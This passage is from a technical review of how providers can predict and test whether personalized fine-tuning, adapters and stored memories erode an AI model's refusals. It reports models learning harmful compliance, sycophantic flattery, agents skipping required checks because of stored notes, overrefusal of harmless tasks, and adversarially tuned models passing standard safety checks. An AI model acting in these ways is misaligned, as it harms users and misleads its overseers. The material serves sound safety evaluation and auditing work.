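In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted a dataset's effects without starting from a known failure. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, some with a recognizable meaning, such as refusing or giving links. They found which features were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones across Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 choices between answers. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B on those choices and measured how its answers changed.

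The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features changed (R² = 0.9), and 58% for changes limited to particular kinds of request. The test requests came from Dolci, so these results don't show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar requests. The analysis also correctly predicted that training on Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, many of the pairs responsible used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer.

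The method can find changes that nobody thought to test for. Dolci contained a cluster of requests for stories about characters whose gas kills the fish in a pond, and for these requests the preferred answer included the scene while the rejected one was a refusal. Ai2, which develops OLMo, notes that researchers already knew to test for harmful compliance, but not for a new tendency to write such stories.

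### When the prediction is wrong

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, simulated training more directly. They averaged the model's internal states on a dataset's items, added a multiple of this average to its internal state as it answered test requests, and measured the effect. This took about a fifth of the computing time of training. The table compares their predictions for Qwen3-14B with the actual results of training. Before training, the model gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time.

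| Training data | Predicted unsafe rate | Actual unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Everyday instructions, some safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted an increase in all four cases, but not which datasets would do the most damage. It rated both sets of everyday instructions as worse than both sets of code, but both sets of code did more damage. In a separate test on preferences, it predicted that the model would name New York City as its favorite place 83% of the time, up from 75.8%. After training, the rate was 3.4%. The team also tried several multiples and reported the one with the best result, which a provider can't do before it knows the dataset's actual effect.

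Still, the method found some things that reading the data did not. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and a keyword search to look for hidden preferences in seemingly unrelated text, and neither found any. On the same data, the internal-state method predicted that Qwen3-14B's preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and it rose to 30.0%.

A language model can do better when the harm is visible in the text. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on the mixture made a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then used each method to remove the 6,000 most suspicious examples and trained the model again.

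| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misbehavior after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Shift in internal state | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Direction learned from reference answers | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judging the text | 97.3% | 0% |

Bad financial advice is visible in the text, so it was easy for the judge to detect. In the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the cause was spread across ordinary data, and filtering with a judge had little effect, while using gradients helped. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise found that gradient methods did best when the training data differed greatly from the situations in which the misbehavior appeared. A provider therefore has reason to use both judge scores and gradient scores.

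Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven habits that OLMo 3 7B had picked up in training, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, by deleting the 10% or 25% of examples most associated with each habit. For most habits this worked no better than deleting examples at random, apparently because almost any chat data brings out an assistant's usual manner. The exception was refusing. The model refused less when they deleted the examples most associated with refusals, and more when they added those examples to a training set of only programming problems. This is encouraging for the narrower purpose of protecting refusals, and it confirms that deleting examples of refusals is a bad idea.

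### A few dozen items

Most of these experiments used thousands of examples, but a typical user may supply only a few dozen. With only four examples, Wang and colleagues' method predicted that a model's preference for Ronald Reagan would rise from 9.4% to 15.6%. With 256 examples, it predicted 16.6%. Training on all 8,747 examples raised the preference to 98.4%, so the method predicted the direction correctly but greatly underestimated the size. However, every example carried the same hidden preference, whereas a user's data is always a mixture, which the researchers didn't test.

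Item scores vary a lot, which makes the average of a small dataset unreliable. In Alpaca, *DataShield*'s scores have a mean of 0.0318 and a standard deviation of 0.0177. If harmful datasets average 0.005 higher and the items are independent, a provider willing to flag 1% of ordinary users would catch about 30% of harmful datasets with 40 items, and nearly all with 400. But the averages for Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose datasets, differ by 0.003. If ordinary users differ that much from each other, the provider won't be able to separate harmful datasets from ordinary ones as reliably, even with 400 items.

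*Where do LLM values come from* reports that 1% of a dataset predicted how training would change a model's values about as well as the full dataset did. For a dataset the size of Dolci, 1% is still 2,600 choices.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) is the study closest to one user's scale, with 200 training examples on Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts refusals from 75 internal features, then simulated one training step on each example to see how the formula changed. The formula was right 69.6% of the time on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The method is useful for investigating a small dataset, but too weak a basis for approving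 or blocking an update.

### Ratings, choices and documents

A thumbs rating comes with only one answer, so there is no second score to subtract. A provider could use the answer's score for a thumbs-up and reverse its sign for a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down on a refusal would then count as a push toward complying, and a thumbs-down on a harmful answer as a push toward refusing. An ordinary content classifier gets these cases wrong. *DataShield* and Goodfire didn't test ratings, so this is only a reasonable extension of their methods. Reversing the sign would also treat a thumbs-down on the bathroom refusal the same way as one on a warranted refusal, so the provider would still need to label which refusals were warranted.

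Choices can make the prediction wrong in a different way. *Where do LLM values come from* describes a dataset whose preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the scores predicted a safer model. Training made it less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what the model would have written. This should be less of a problem when both answers come from the current model. For an edit, or a choice recorded under an older model, the provider should also compare the preferred answer with the current model's own.

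Documents are the type of data most likely to cause false alarms. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified features that became stronger when they trained four open models on subtly harmful advice. Artificially strengthening one of these features made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these pages did not reliably cause misbehavior, but training on model-written questions and answers with the same content did. So a novelist's chapters about a tyrant might get a high score but have little effect on the model's behavior.

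### What removing items costs the user

In the main *DataShield* tests, filtering hardly affected general usefulness. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68.1% of the time with all the data and 67.7% with a fifth removed. *Concept Influence* reports that training on the safest 5% of a dataset was enough to match the instruction-following ability of a model trained on all of it. But *DataShield*'s filtering still left about 32,000 Alpaca examples, many of which teach similar things. A user with 40 items would lose eight under the 20% rule, and those might be the only ones that show how they like their reports laid out.

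The items that *DataShield* flagged include a list of quotations and an answer about the signs of a cheating partner. A variant that keeps the item but excludes the riskiest parts of the answer from training masked parts of a list of burger restaurants in Chicago. A user who likes lists could lose much of the data that shows this preference, and the usefulness test wouldn't detect the loss because it doesn't measure whether the model learned one person's tastes.

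The provider can also keep the item and change what the model learns from it. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behavior, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In a personal reward model, a harmful answer might score 2.0 and a refusal 1.5. If s is 0.8 for the harmful answer and 0.1 for the refusal, a λ of 1 changes the scores to 1.2 and 1.4, so the refusal ranks first. Two pasta recipes would have about the same s, so the model would still rank them by the user's preference.

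Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (weights), this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. But it can also change behaviors it doesn't target. Penalizing one formatting habit, such as bold text, often made the model use fewer emoji and tables too. Penalizing compliance might similarly make answers less direct, so the provider should check that the model still follows the user's harmless preferences.

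### When the model changes

A trait's direction seems fairly durable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from early in a model's training still influenced the same traits in the finished model. Old item scores may still be out of date, because an item's effect depends on the current weights. Training can also weaken a direction's effect. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by pushing the model's internal state away from refusing during training, so that the model would learn to compensate. Afterward, the refusal direction had less influence on refusals. Computing a new direction from the trained model only partly solved the problem.

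A provider should recompute the scores whenever it changes the shared model, and occasionally with the user's adapter attached. *DataShield* took 64 minutes to process about 14,000 examples, so 40 items would take around 11 seconds at that rate. Privacy may be a bigger concern than computing time, because the provider must keep the user's items to rescore them.

It is still unknown how well these scores work on leading commercial models, because all the training experiments used open models. *DataShield* and the study by Bhalla and colleagues tested models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Goodfire's removal experiment and Rosser and Lee's filtering of habits used 7-billion-parameter models, and Habibi and colleagues used one with 3 billion. None of these studies trained a model on a real customer's personalization data.

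Differences between languages are another reason to recalibrate. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the direction for a model's assistant character in English with the same direction in other languages. The similarity averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.71 for those with little, where 1 means identical. If the refusal direction varies in the same way, a check built on English reference answers will be less accurate for speakers of less common languages, so the provider should add reference answers in those languages.

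## Testing the model after the update

A post-update test compares the original and updated models' answers to the same requests. This measures the update's effect directly, whereas scores computed from a user's data only predict it. But small tests miss real changes, and results vary because both training and answering involve chance.

### Running the comparison

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of harmful requests that the provider's policy says to refuse, and a set of harmless requests that resemble them, such as how to kill a frozen program.
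2. Send both sets to the original model without any user data, and to the updated model with the user's adapter attached or profile loaded. Keep all other settings the same as in the live service.
3. Have a judge, usually another language model, mark each answer as a refusal or not. The judge should see the request and the answer, but not which model wrote it or what the profile contains.
4. Compare the two verdicts on each request, and count how many changed in each direction.

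Testing on both harmless and harmful requests helps show whether the update changed only the refusals it was meant to change. If the pharmacist's updated model refuses 5% of the harmless requests, down from 30%, and still answers 2% of the harmful ones, the update has done what the pharmacist wanted. If the model also answers more of the harmful requests, it has learned to refuse less in general. A model that refuses more of everything would look safer if tested only on harmful requests, but the user would be worse off.

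Test requests should be ones where the right response doesn't depend on who is asking. For example, a question about lethal doses would be a poor choice if the provider's policy allows a fuller answer to pharmacists. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *The Memory Trap* when they compared AI agents with and without memory, so any harmful difference had to come from the memory.

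If the personal context has several parts, the provider can test them separately. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with no personal context, with a user profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. If refusals weaken only when the memories are present, the provider knows to fix those.

The original model is the same for every user, so the provider can reuse its answers until the shared model changes. The provider should collect those answers several times and average the results, because a single unusual run would distort every user's comparison.

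### How many requests

Suppose the original model answers 2% of the harmful requests and the provider wants to detect a rise to 6%. For two separate samples, the number of requests per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.06. The 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of finding a change when there is none, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 370 requests per model. Detecting a smaller rise takes far more requests, for example about 3,800 per model for a rise from 2% to 3%.

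Both models receive the same requests, so the provider can use a paired test, which usually needs fewer. McNemar's test ignores every request on which the models agree. If b is the number of requests that only the updated model answers, and c is the number that only the original answers, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that out of 400 harmful requests the original model answers 8 and the updated model answers 24, with b = 20 and c = 4. The statistic is 16²/24, or 10.7, and a value this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) also used McNemar's test to compare personalized models because they had all answered identical questions.

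How much pairing helps depends on how many verdicts change in the opposite direction:

| Newly answered | Newly refused | Requests needed to detect the rise from 2% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | About 190 |
| 5% | 1% | About 290 |
| 6% | 2% | About 390 |

In the last row, pairing has no advantage. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated that, for 40 pairs of models on accuracy tests, the paired test typically needed 2.15 times fewer questions (range 1.33 to 5.39). *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned a paired comparison with at least 197 conversations per model, enough to detect a change about as large as the one in the table. A provider that doesn't yet know how often verdicts reverse should plan on 370 or more.

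These numbers assume a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as harmful answers, the measured rates become about 4% and 8%, and the unpaired test needs about 565 requests instead of 370.

The set of harmless requests needs to be about as large, because detecting a rise in unwarranted refusals from 5% to 10% takes about 430 requests per model.

### When the test finds no failures

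An updated model that refuses all 330 harmful requests in a test may still answer others. If the model answers a fraction p of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in the test is (1 − p)^330. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.9%, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.9%. At that rate, a user who made 100 harmful requests would get an answer to about one. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

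The overall failure rate can also hide a serious problem with one type of request. If the provider divides 370 requests among 13 categories, each category gets about 28, and a category with no failures could still have a true failure rate of 10%. A 30-point rise in one category would add only 2.3 points to the overall rate, which a test of this size would often miss. A provider that wants to protect a particular category, such as self-harm instructions, has to test that category with a few hundred requests.

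When failures are very rare, even large tests can't show whether fine-tuning made them more or less common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 answers per model typically contain no failures. It proposes strengthening the difference between the original and fine-tuned models until failures are common enough to count, then estimating the rate at normal strength. This saves a great deal of computation, but the estimate depends on the failure rate changing predictably with the strength.

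*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any fixed testing budget there is a harm rate below which finding zero failures is uninformative, however varied the requests are. For harm rates below that, the paper recommends seeking other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests. It also notes that the harm rate depends on what counts as harmful. A judge that also flags partial answers will find more failures, so the provider may be able to detect a change in partial answers before the model starts to comply fully.

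### Choosing the baseline

The provider should compare each new version with the original model, not with the previous version. Suppose the original model has a harmful-compliance rate of 2%, and each weekly update to the user's adapter raises it by one percentage point. If the provider allows a rise of up to three points from one version to the next, every update will pass, and the rate will reach 22% after 20 updates. The fourth update would fail if the same limit applied to the total rise from the original model.

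A statistical test can also miss small increases. With 370 requests per model, it would detect a rise from 2% to 3% only about 14% of the time.

When the provider eventually replaces the shared model, it should compare the personalized version with the new shared model. It should also check that the new shared model isn't less safe than the old one, because otherwise the baseline can become less safe over time, just as the adapters can.

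The test itself can also change. In the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that OpenAI's safety test rejected a model trained with the same data and settings as one that had passed. A provider should save the test requests and the judge's version and instructions, and rerun the baseline whenever it changes any of them.

### The same model can get different scores

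Chat services usually add some randomness to their answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable next token. Higher temperatures make it more likely to choose less probable ones.

To measure how much this affects refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices). A judge classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the verdict varied across the 20 attempts for 18–28% of the requests. Even at a temperature of zero, it varied for 5–12%, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging.

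In a similar experiment, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeated a fixed set of prompts and found an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero to reduce randomness therefore doesn't guarantee the same refusals every time, and it makes the test less realistic if the live service uses a higher temperature.

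For Llama-3.1-8B, one answer gave the same verdict as repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one answer per request at zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is good advice for deciding how a model treats a particular request. But to measure the overall rate with a fixed number of answers, a provider should use more requests instead. If B is the variance between requests and W is the variance between answers to the same request, the average over m requests with k answers each has a variance of

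(B + W/k) / m

With 400 answers, the variance is (B + W)/400 for 400 different requests, but (4B + W)/400 for 100 requests answered four times each.

The choice of requests also affects how reliable and informative the test is. When Larsen grouped the requests by topic, 89% of those about copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A test with many copyright requests would therefore be noisy and reveal little about more serious harm.

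The choice of judge also affects the results. Verdicts changed on 32% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B with one judge and on 27.3% with another. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both labeled. That much disagreement could easily hide a four-point rise if the provider used different judges for the original and updated models.

Before testing any updates, the provider should run the original model twice on the same requests and compare the results. If 2% of requests change from refusal to compliance between the two runs, and another 2% change the other way, the provider can expect results like those in the last row of the table above.

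### Training adds more variation

The experiments so far vary the answers of one finished model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also examined the effect of retraining a model on the same data. The researchers saved 150 versions of two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, at different stages of training and with different random seeds, and tested them on 440 harmful requests in 44 categories.

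In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with from 73% to 82% of the requests across five training runs that used the same Dolly data for the same length of time and differed only in the seed. If the five resulting models were equally safe, chance variation in their answers to 440 requests would usually produce a range of about 5 points, and less here because all five got the same requests. Most of the nine-point gap therefore probably came from differences in training.

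When the team repeated the test on the same model, the results also varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. One version of Llama refused to insult foreign students in one run and wrote racist insults in another.

These were small models trained on more than 14,000 examples, so a personal adapter may vary less. Still, a provider should test the adapter that the user will get, because one adapter passing doesn't guarantee that a second one trained on the same data with the same procedure would pass.

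The researchers also trained Llama on the same requests, but with answers the model had written itself instead of human-written ones. Harmful compliance rose much less. A provider that sees a loss of refusals could train a second adapter this way as a control, to find out whether the cause is the user's data or the training procedure.

By contrast, GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service than before, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test requests on that subject. A provider should exempt its own tests from such monitoring, which could otherwise interrupt them.

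### Ordinary memories can weaken refusals

Stored memories can make a model comply with more harmful requests even when every memory is true and harmless. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PS-Bench to measure this. The test uses long, ordinary conversation histories for ten fictional people, covering subjects such as work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored and retrieved information from these histories. For each of 750 harmful requests, the memory system gave the model three memories. The comparison model received the same general instructions but no user information.

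The table shows the average share of requests that got a harmful answer. The last two columns give the lowest and highest results among the five memory systems.

| Model | No memory | Lowest with memory | Highest with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

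Every combination of memory system and model raised the rate, by 16% to 244% of its original level. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract facts, had the smallest effect on four of the five models. Systems that kept detailed records of events generally raised the rate more, although one of them, A-Mem, had the smallest effect on GPT-4o.

Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation", meaning that the memories suggest an innocent reason for a harmful request. For example, a model that had refused a dangerous request about fire answered it after retrieving memories of the user's hiking trips, apparently because it took the question to be about campfires. The memories also moved Qwen3-8B's internal state on harmful requests closer to its state on harmless ones.

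The team tested this explanation by adding conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or depression. Harmful answers increased mainly in the matching category and stayed level or fell in others. A provider that uses the same general test for every user could therefore miss the one subject on which a user's memories have made the model more likely to give harmful answers.

Requests based on the user's own life revealed more of the problem than general requests did. Without memory, Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to about 11% of the personal requests, roughly the same as for the general ones. With the MemOS memory system, the rate rose to 29% for personal requests and 23% for general ones. The rate also varied between users, from 16% for Evan, whose history was mostly daily routines, to 41% for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional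 support.

More context led to more harmful answers. With a system called LDAgent, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 25% of requests with one memory, 28% with three and 31% with ten. With three memories, adding a description of the user's personality raised the rate from 28% to 34%. The provider should therefore test with as much context as the live service would load, and repeat the test as the profile grows.

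The automatic judge seems to have worked well here, as its verdicts matched people's on 96.3% of 160 answers. But some of the requests are questions many providers would allow, such as why the president is stupid or whether the user should sell sex. The absolute rates depend on PS-Bench's definition of harm, and a provider should use its own policy to decide which refusals are warranted.

A reminder can undo much of the damage. The team had the model identify memories that might make a request seem acceptable, then told it not to relax its standards because of them. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the rate for MemOS from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the rate without memory. MemOS still answered questions about the user's past about as well as before, but A-Mem became noticeably worse at this.

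### Personal context can also raise refusals

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found nearly the opposite. He gave eight models 176 harmful tasks that required several steps and tools, along with harmless versions of them. Each model received the tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

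The biography described an ordinary office job and some hobbies. Most models refused more often when they had it, and more often still when it mentioned mental health:

| Model and tasks | Refusals with no biography | With biography | With biography and mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2, harmful | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2, harmful | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
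| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

The effects on harmful tasks were modest, and not all remained statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. The result in the last row is more worrying for users: Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed on harmful tasks, because it already refused nearly all of them, but it refused many more harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have missed that increase.

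Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2, so the choice of models doesn't explain why their results conflict. The model's harmful answers more than doubled in PS-Bench, while Yildirim found that it completed fewer harmful tasks.

The relevance of the context is a more likely explanation. PS-Bench's memory systems retrieve memories related to each request, which tend to make the request seem reasonable. A job as a project coordinator and a liking for movies don't justify any particular harmful task. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that unrelated themes did little damage. The mental health sentence may also have made the models more careful, since they might treat it as a sign that the user is vulnerable.

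The format may matter too. Yildirim placed the biography directly before the task in the user's message, while PS-Bench labeled the memories and invited the model to use them when appropriate. Yildirim's models also had to carry out tasks with tools rather than only answer a question. Neither study varied all of these factors, so their relative importance is unknown. A provider should test with each user's real profile, loaded the way its service loads it, because a generic biography could make a weakened model look safer than it is.

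### Notes that apply too widely

Newer models have related problems. Liang and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding task, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it not to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this for future sessions. The researchers then loaded the note during simulated high-stakes tasks, where the agent should have asked the user or checked something first.

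Without notes, the two Claude models skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66–81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. These experiments measured careless actions, not compliance with harmful requests. But a note that a user dislikes refusals about cleaning products could similarly reduce refusals on all other topics.

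The notes came only from coding chores but did about as much damage on everyday tasks. In PS-Bench, the damage was mostly limited to requests on subjects that matched the memories. This difference makes sense, because a memory of money trouble provides an excuse only for certain requests, while "don't ask for confirmation" can apply to any task. The provider therefore needs both a broad test and extra requests on the subjects in the user's profile.

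The two studies also give conflicting evidence about how to store memories. In PS-Bench, the more abstract memories usually did the least harm. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a short note did more harm than the full transcript in every comparison for these two models, often because the note left out the circumstances in which the user had given permission. Neither format is safe enough to use without testing.

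Reading the notes doesn't replace the test either. A language model classified 93% of 599 notes as giving broader permission than the user had given, but the breadth of that permission didn't reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

### What OpenAI's release tests missed

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that a model can pass many tests and still be unfit for release. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account describes what the pre-release tests covered.

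OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It had some tests for problems such as invented facts and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. Its researchers were studying related behavior, including emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

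In the small trial before release, OpenAI looked at users' ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. Ratings had also helped to train the model, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence that the training had worked as intended. A model that had learned to flatter users for a thumbs-up would get good ratings too.

The same mistake would be easy to make with personalization. The landlord who wants to read tenants' messages would probably be pleased with a model that explains how. A user's satisfaction shows whether the update matches the user's preferences, but not whether the model still refuses what it should.

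Some of OpenAI's expert testers had been more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. The company later said it had been wrong to put users' positive reactions ahead of the testers' doubts. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned an early trial for users willing to give feedback.

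A provider can't have experts talk to millions of personalized models, but it can have them talk to a random sample and some of the models that changed most. Its automatic tests should also cover more than refusals. In the study by Wang and colleagues, profiles and retrieved memories worsened sycophancy by an average of 61.7%, which a harmful-compliance rate would not measure.

### Changes inside the model

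A model's internal states can change before its answers do. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a test that checks for such changes without generating any answers. The test runs 10 to 30 prompts through the original and the tuned model and computes the difference between their internal states. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model breaks this difference into features. The test discards features that mainly reflect style, such as punctuation, and adds up the squares of the rest to get a score. A provider would flag a model whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average for updates known to be harmless.

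Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical training data for Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 1% harmful examples, the scores separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly (AUC 1.000). A test of the model's answers artificially exaggerated the difference between the two models, but still gave no signal until the share of harmful examples reached 7.5%, when 4 of 30 answers were harmful.

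That comparison understates how well testing answers can work. Finding no harmful answers among 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, so a test with several hundred requests might have detected the problem earlier. Still, when failures are too rare to count, a provider needs another kind of evidence, which an internal check could provide.

The test works less well on personal adapters. When Parekh trained a small adapter instead of the whole model, the AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.85 means that a provider that flags 1% of harmless updates would catch only about 20% of the contaminated ones. Parekh argues that such a small adapter can't implant much harm either. But an adapter can make a model much less safe, as when Llama-3.1-8B answered nearly half of the harmful requests after its adapter was trained on 5,000 harmless examples.

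The experiments also used overtly harmful data, much of which item screening might catch. It is unclear whether CANARY would detect an update that made the model unsafe through individually acceptable items. When Parekh trained the model on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens, the AUC was about 0.5, so the test did not flag these updates. That is the right result if the model stayed safe, but an update that weakened refusals through harmless-looking data might get the same score.

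All four models in the study had about 2 billion parameters or fewer. On one, SmolLM2-1.7B, the AUC was only about 0.82 even without an adapter. CANARY also needs a trusted original model for comparison, which a provider of personalized models already has.

CANARY could be useful for deciding which adapters to test first, because processing 30 prompts twice takes far less computation than writing and judging 370 answers. Its scores can also help to choose test requests. In one of Parekh's experiments, the highest-scoring quarter of the prompts produced harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for those in the middle of the score range. Before relying on the scores to skip any tests, a provider should train some adapters on ordinary user data, test their answers in full, and count how many unsafe adapters CANARY would have missed.

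## Letting an auditor see both the data and the model

A fixed set of test requests can miss an unsafe update if the model gives harmful answers only to requests that resemble the user's data. An auditor who has read the data can write such requests. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used a language model as the auditor. They measured how well it did with the data alone, with the model alone, and with both.

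### How the audit works

The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that chose its own next step. It had up to six tools:

- reading training examples one at a time
- getting a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model
- putting the same question to the original and the tuned model
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running that benchmark in a form adapted to the training data
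- writing and running short programs

Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the reasons for it. A provider would block any model that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

The test covered 13 models that Egler and colleagues had tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful, and all eight had passed the existing checks. The five harmless ones were tuned on Alpaca, a chat dataset called HelpSteer, protein data, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code labeled as teaching material. For most sets of tools, the researchers audited each model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

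The evidence of harm was in different places for different models. For some, a reader could notice a suspicious pattern after a few training examples, although each example was acceptable on its own. For others, the evidence was in a small part of the data, or appeared only when a request resembled the training examples. In one case, the data contained no readable evidence.

Screening single items did badly here. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, a harmless dataset, including a passage about people's fear of death.

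### What each tool added

The table shows the share of harmful audits that scored above the threshold, for three different limits on false positives.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
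| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 1% false positive rate, checking only the data or only the standard benchmark flagged the model in about a fifth of the audits of harmful models. Combining both with free questioning raised this to 35.6%, and adapting the benchmark raised it to 47.7%. Questioning alone was almost useless, because an auditor who hasn't seen the data has little idea what to ask. The best result was 56.2%, so nearly half of the audits of harmful models would still have let the model through.

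### Why reading the data sharpens the test

In one audit, the tuned model gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the requests in the standard benchmark, which looks safe. When the auditor put the same requests in a form it had seen in the training data, the rate rose to 51%. In four other audits, the rate was between 0.7% and 14% on the standard requests and between 31% and 84% on the adapted ones.

An auditor who can reword requests freely can get a harmful answer from almost any model, so it also has to try the same wording on the original model. In the first example, the original model gave harmful answers to only 5.3% of the adapted requests, compared with 51% for the updated model. About a dozen requests per model would usually reveal a gap that large.

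The same approach should work for personalization, because most of the damage from memories in PS-Bench occurred when the request and the memory were about the same subject. An auditor who reads that a user has money trouble can write more test requests about money.

### Why more tools did not always help

The strangest result in the table is the drop in detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, which seems to have come from giving the auditor a summary of the data on top of the adapted benchmark. Letting the auditor write programs seems to have restored detection.

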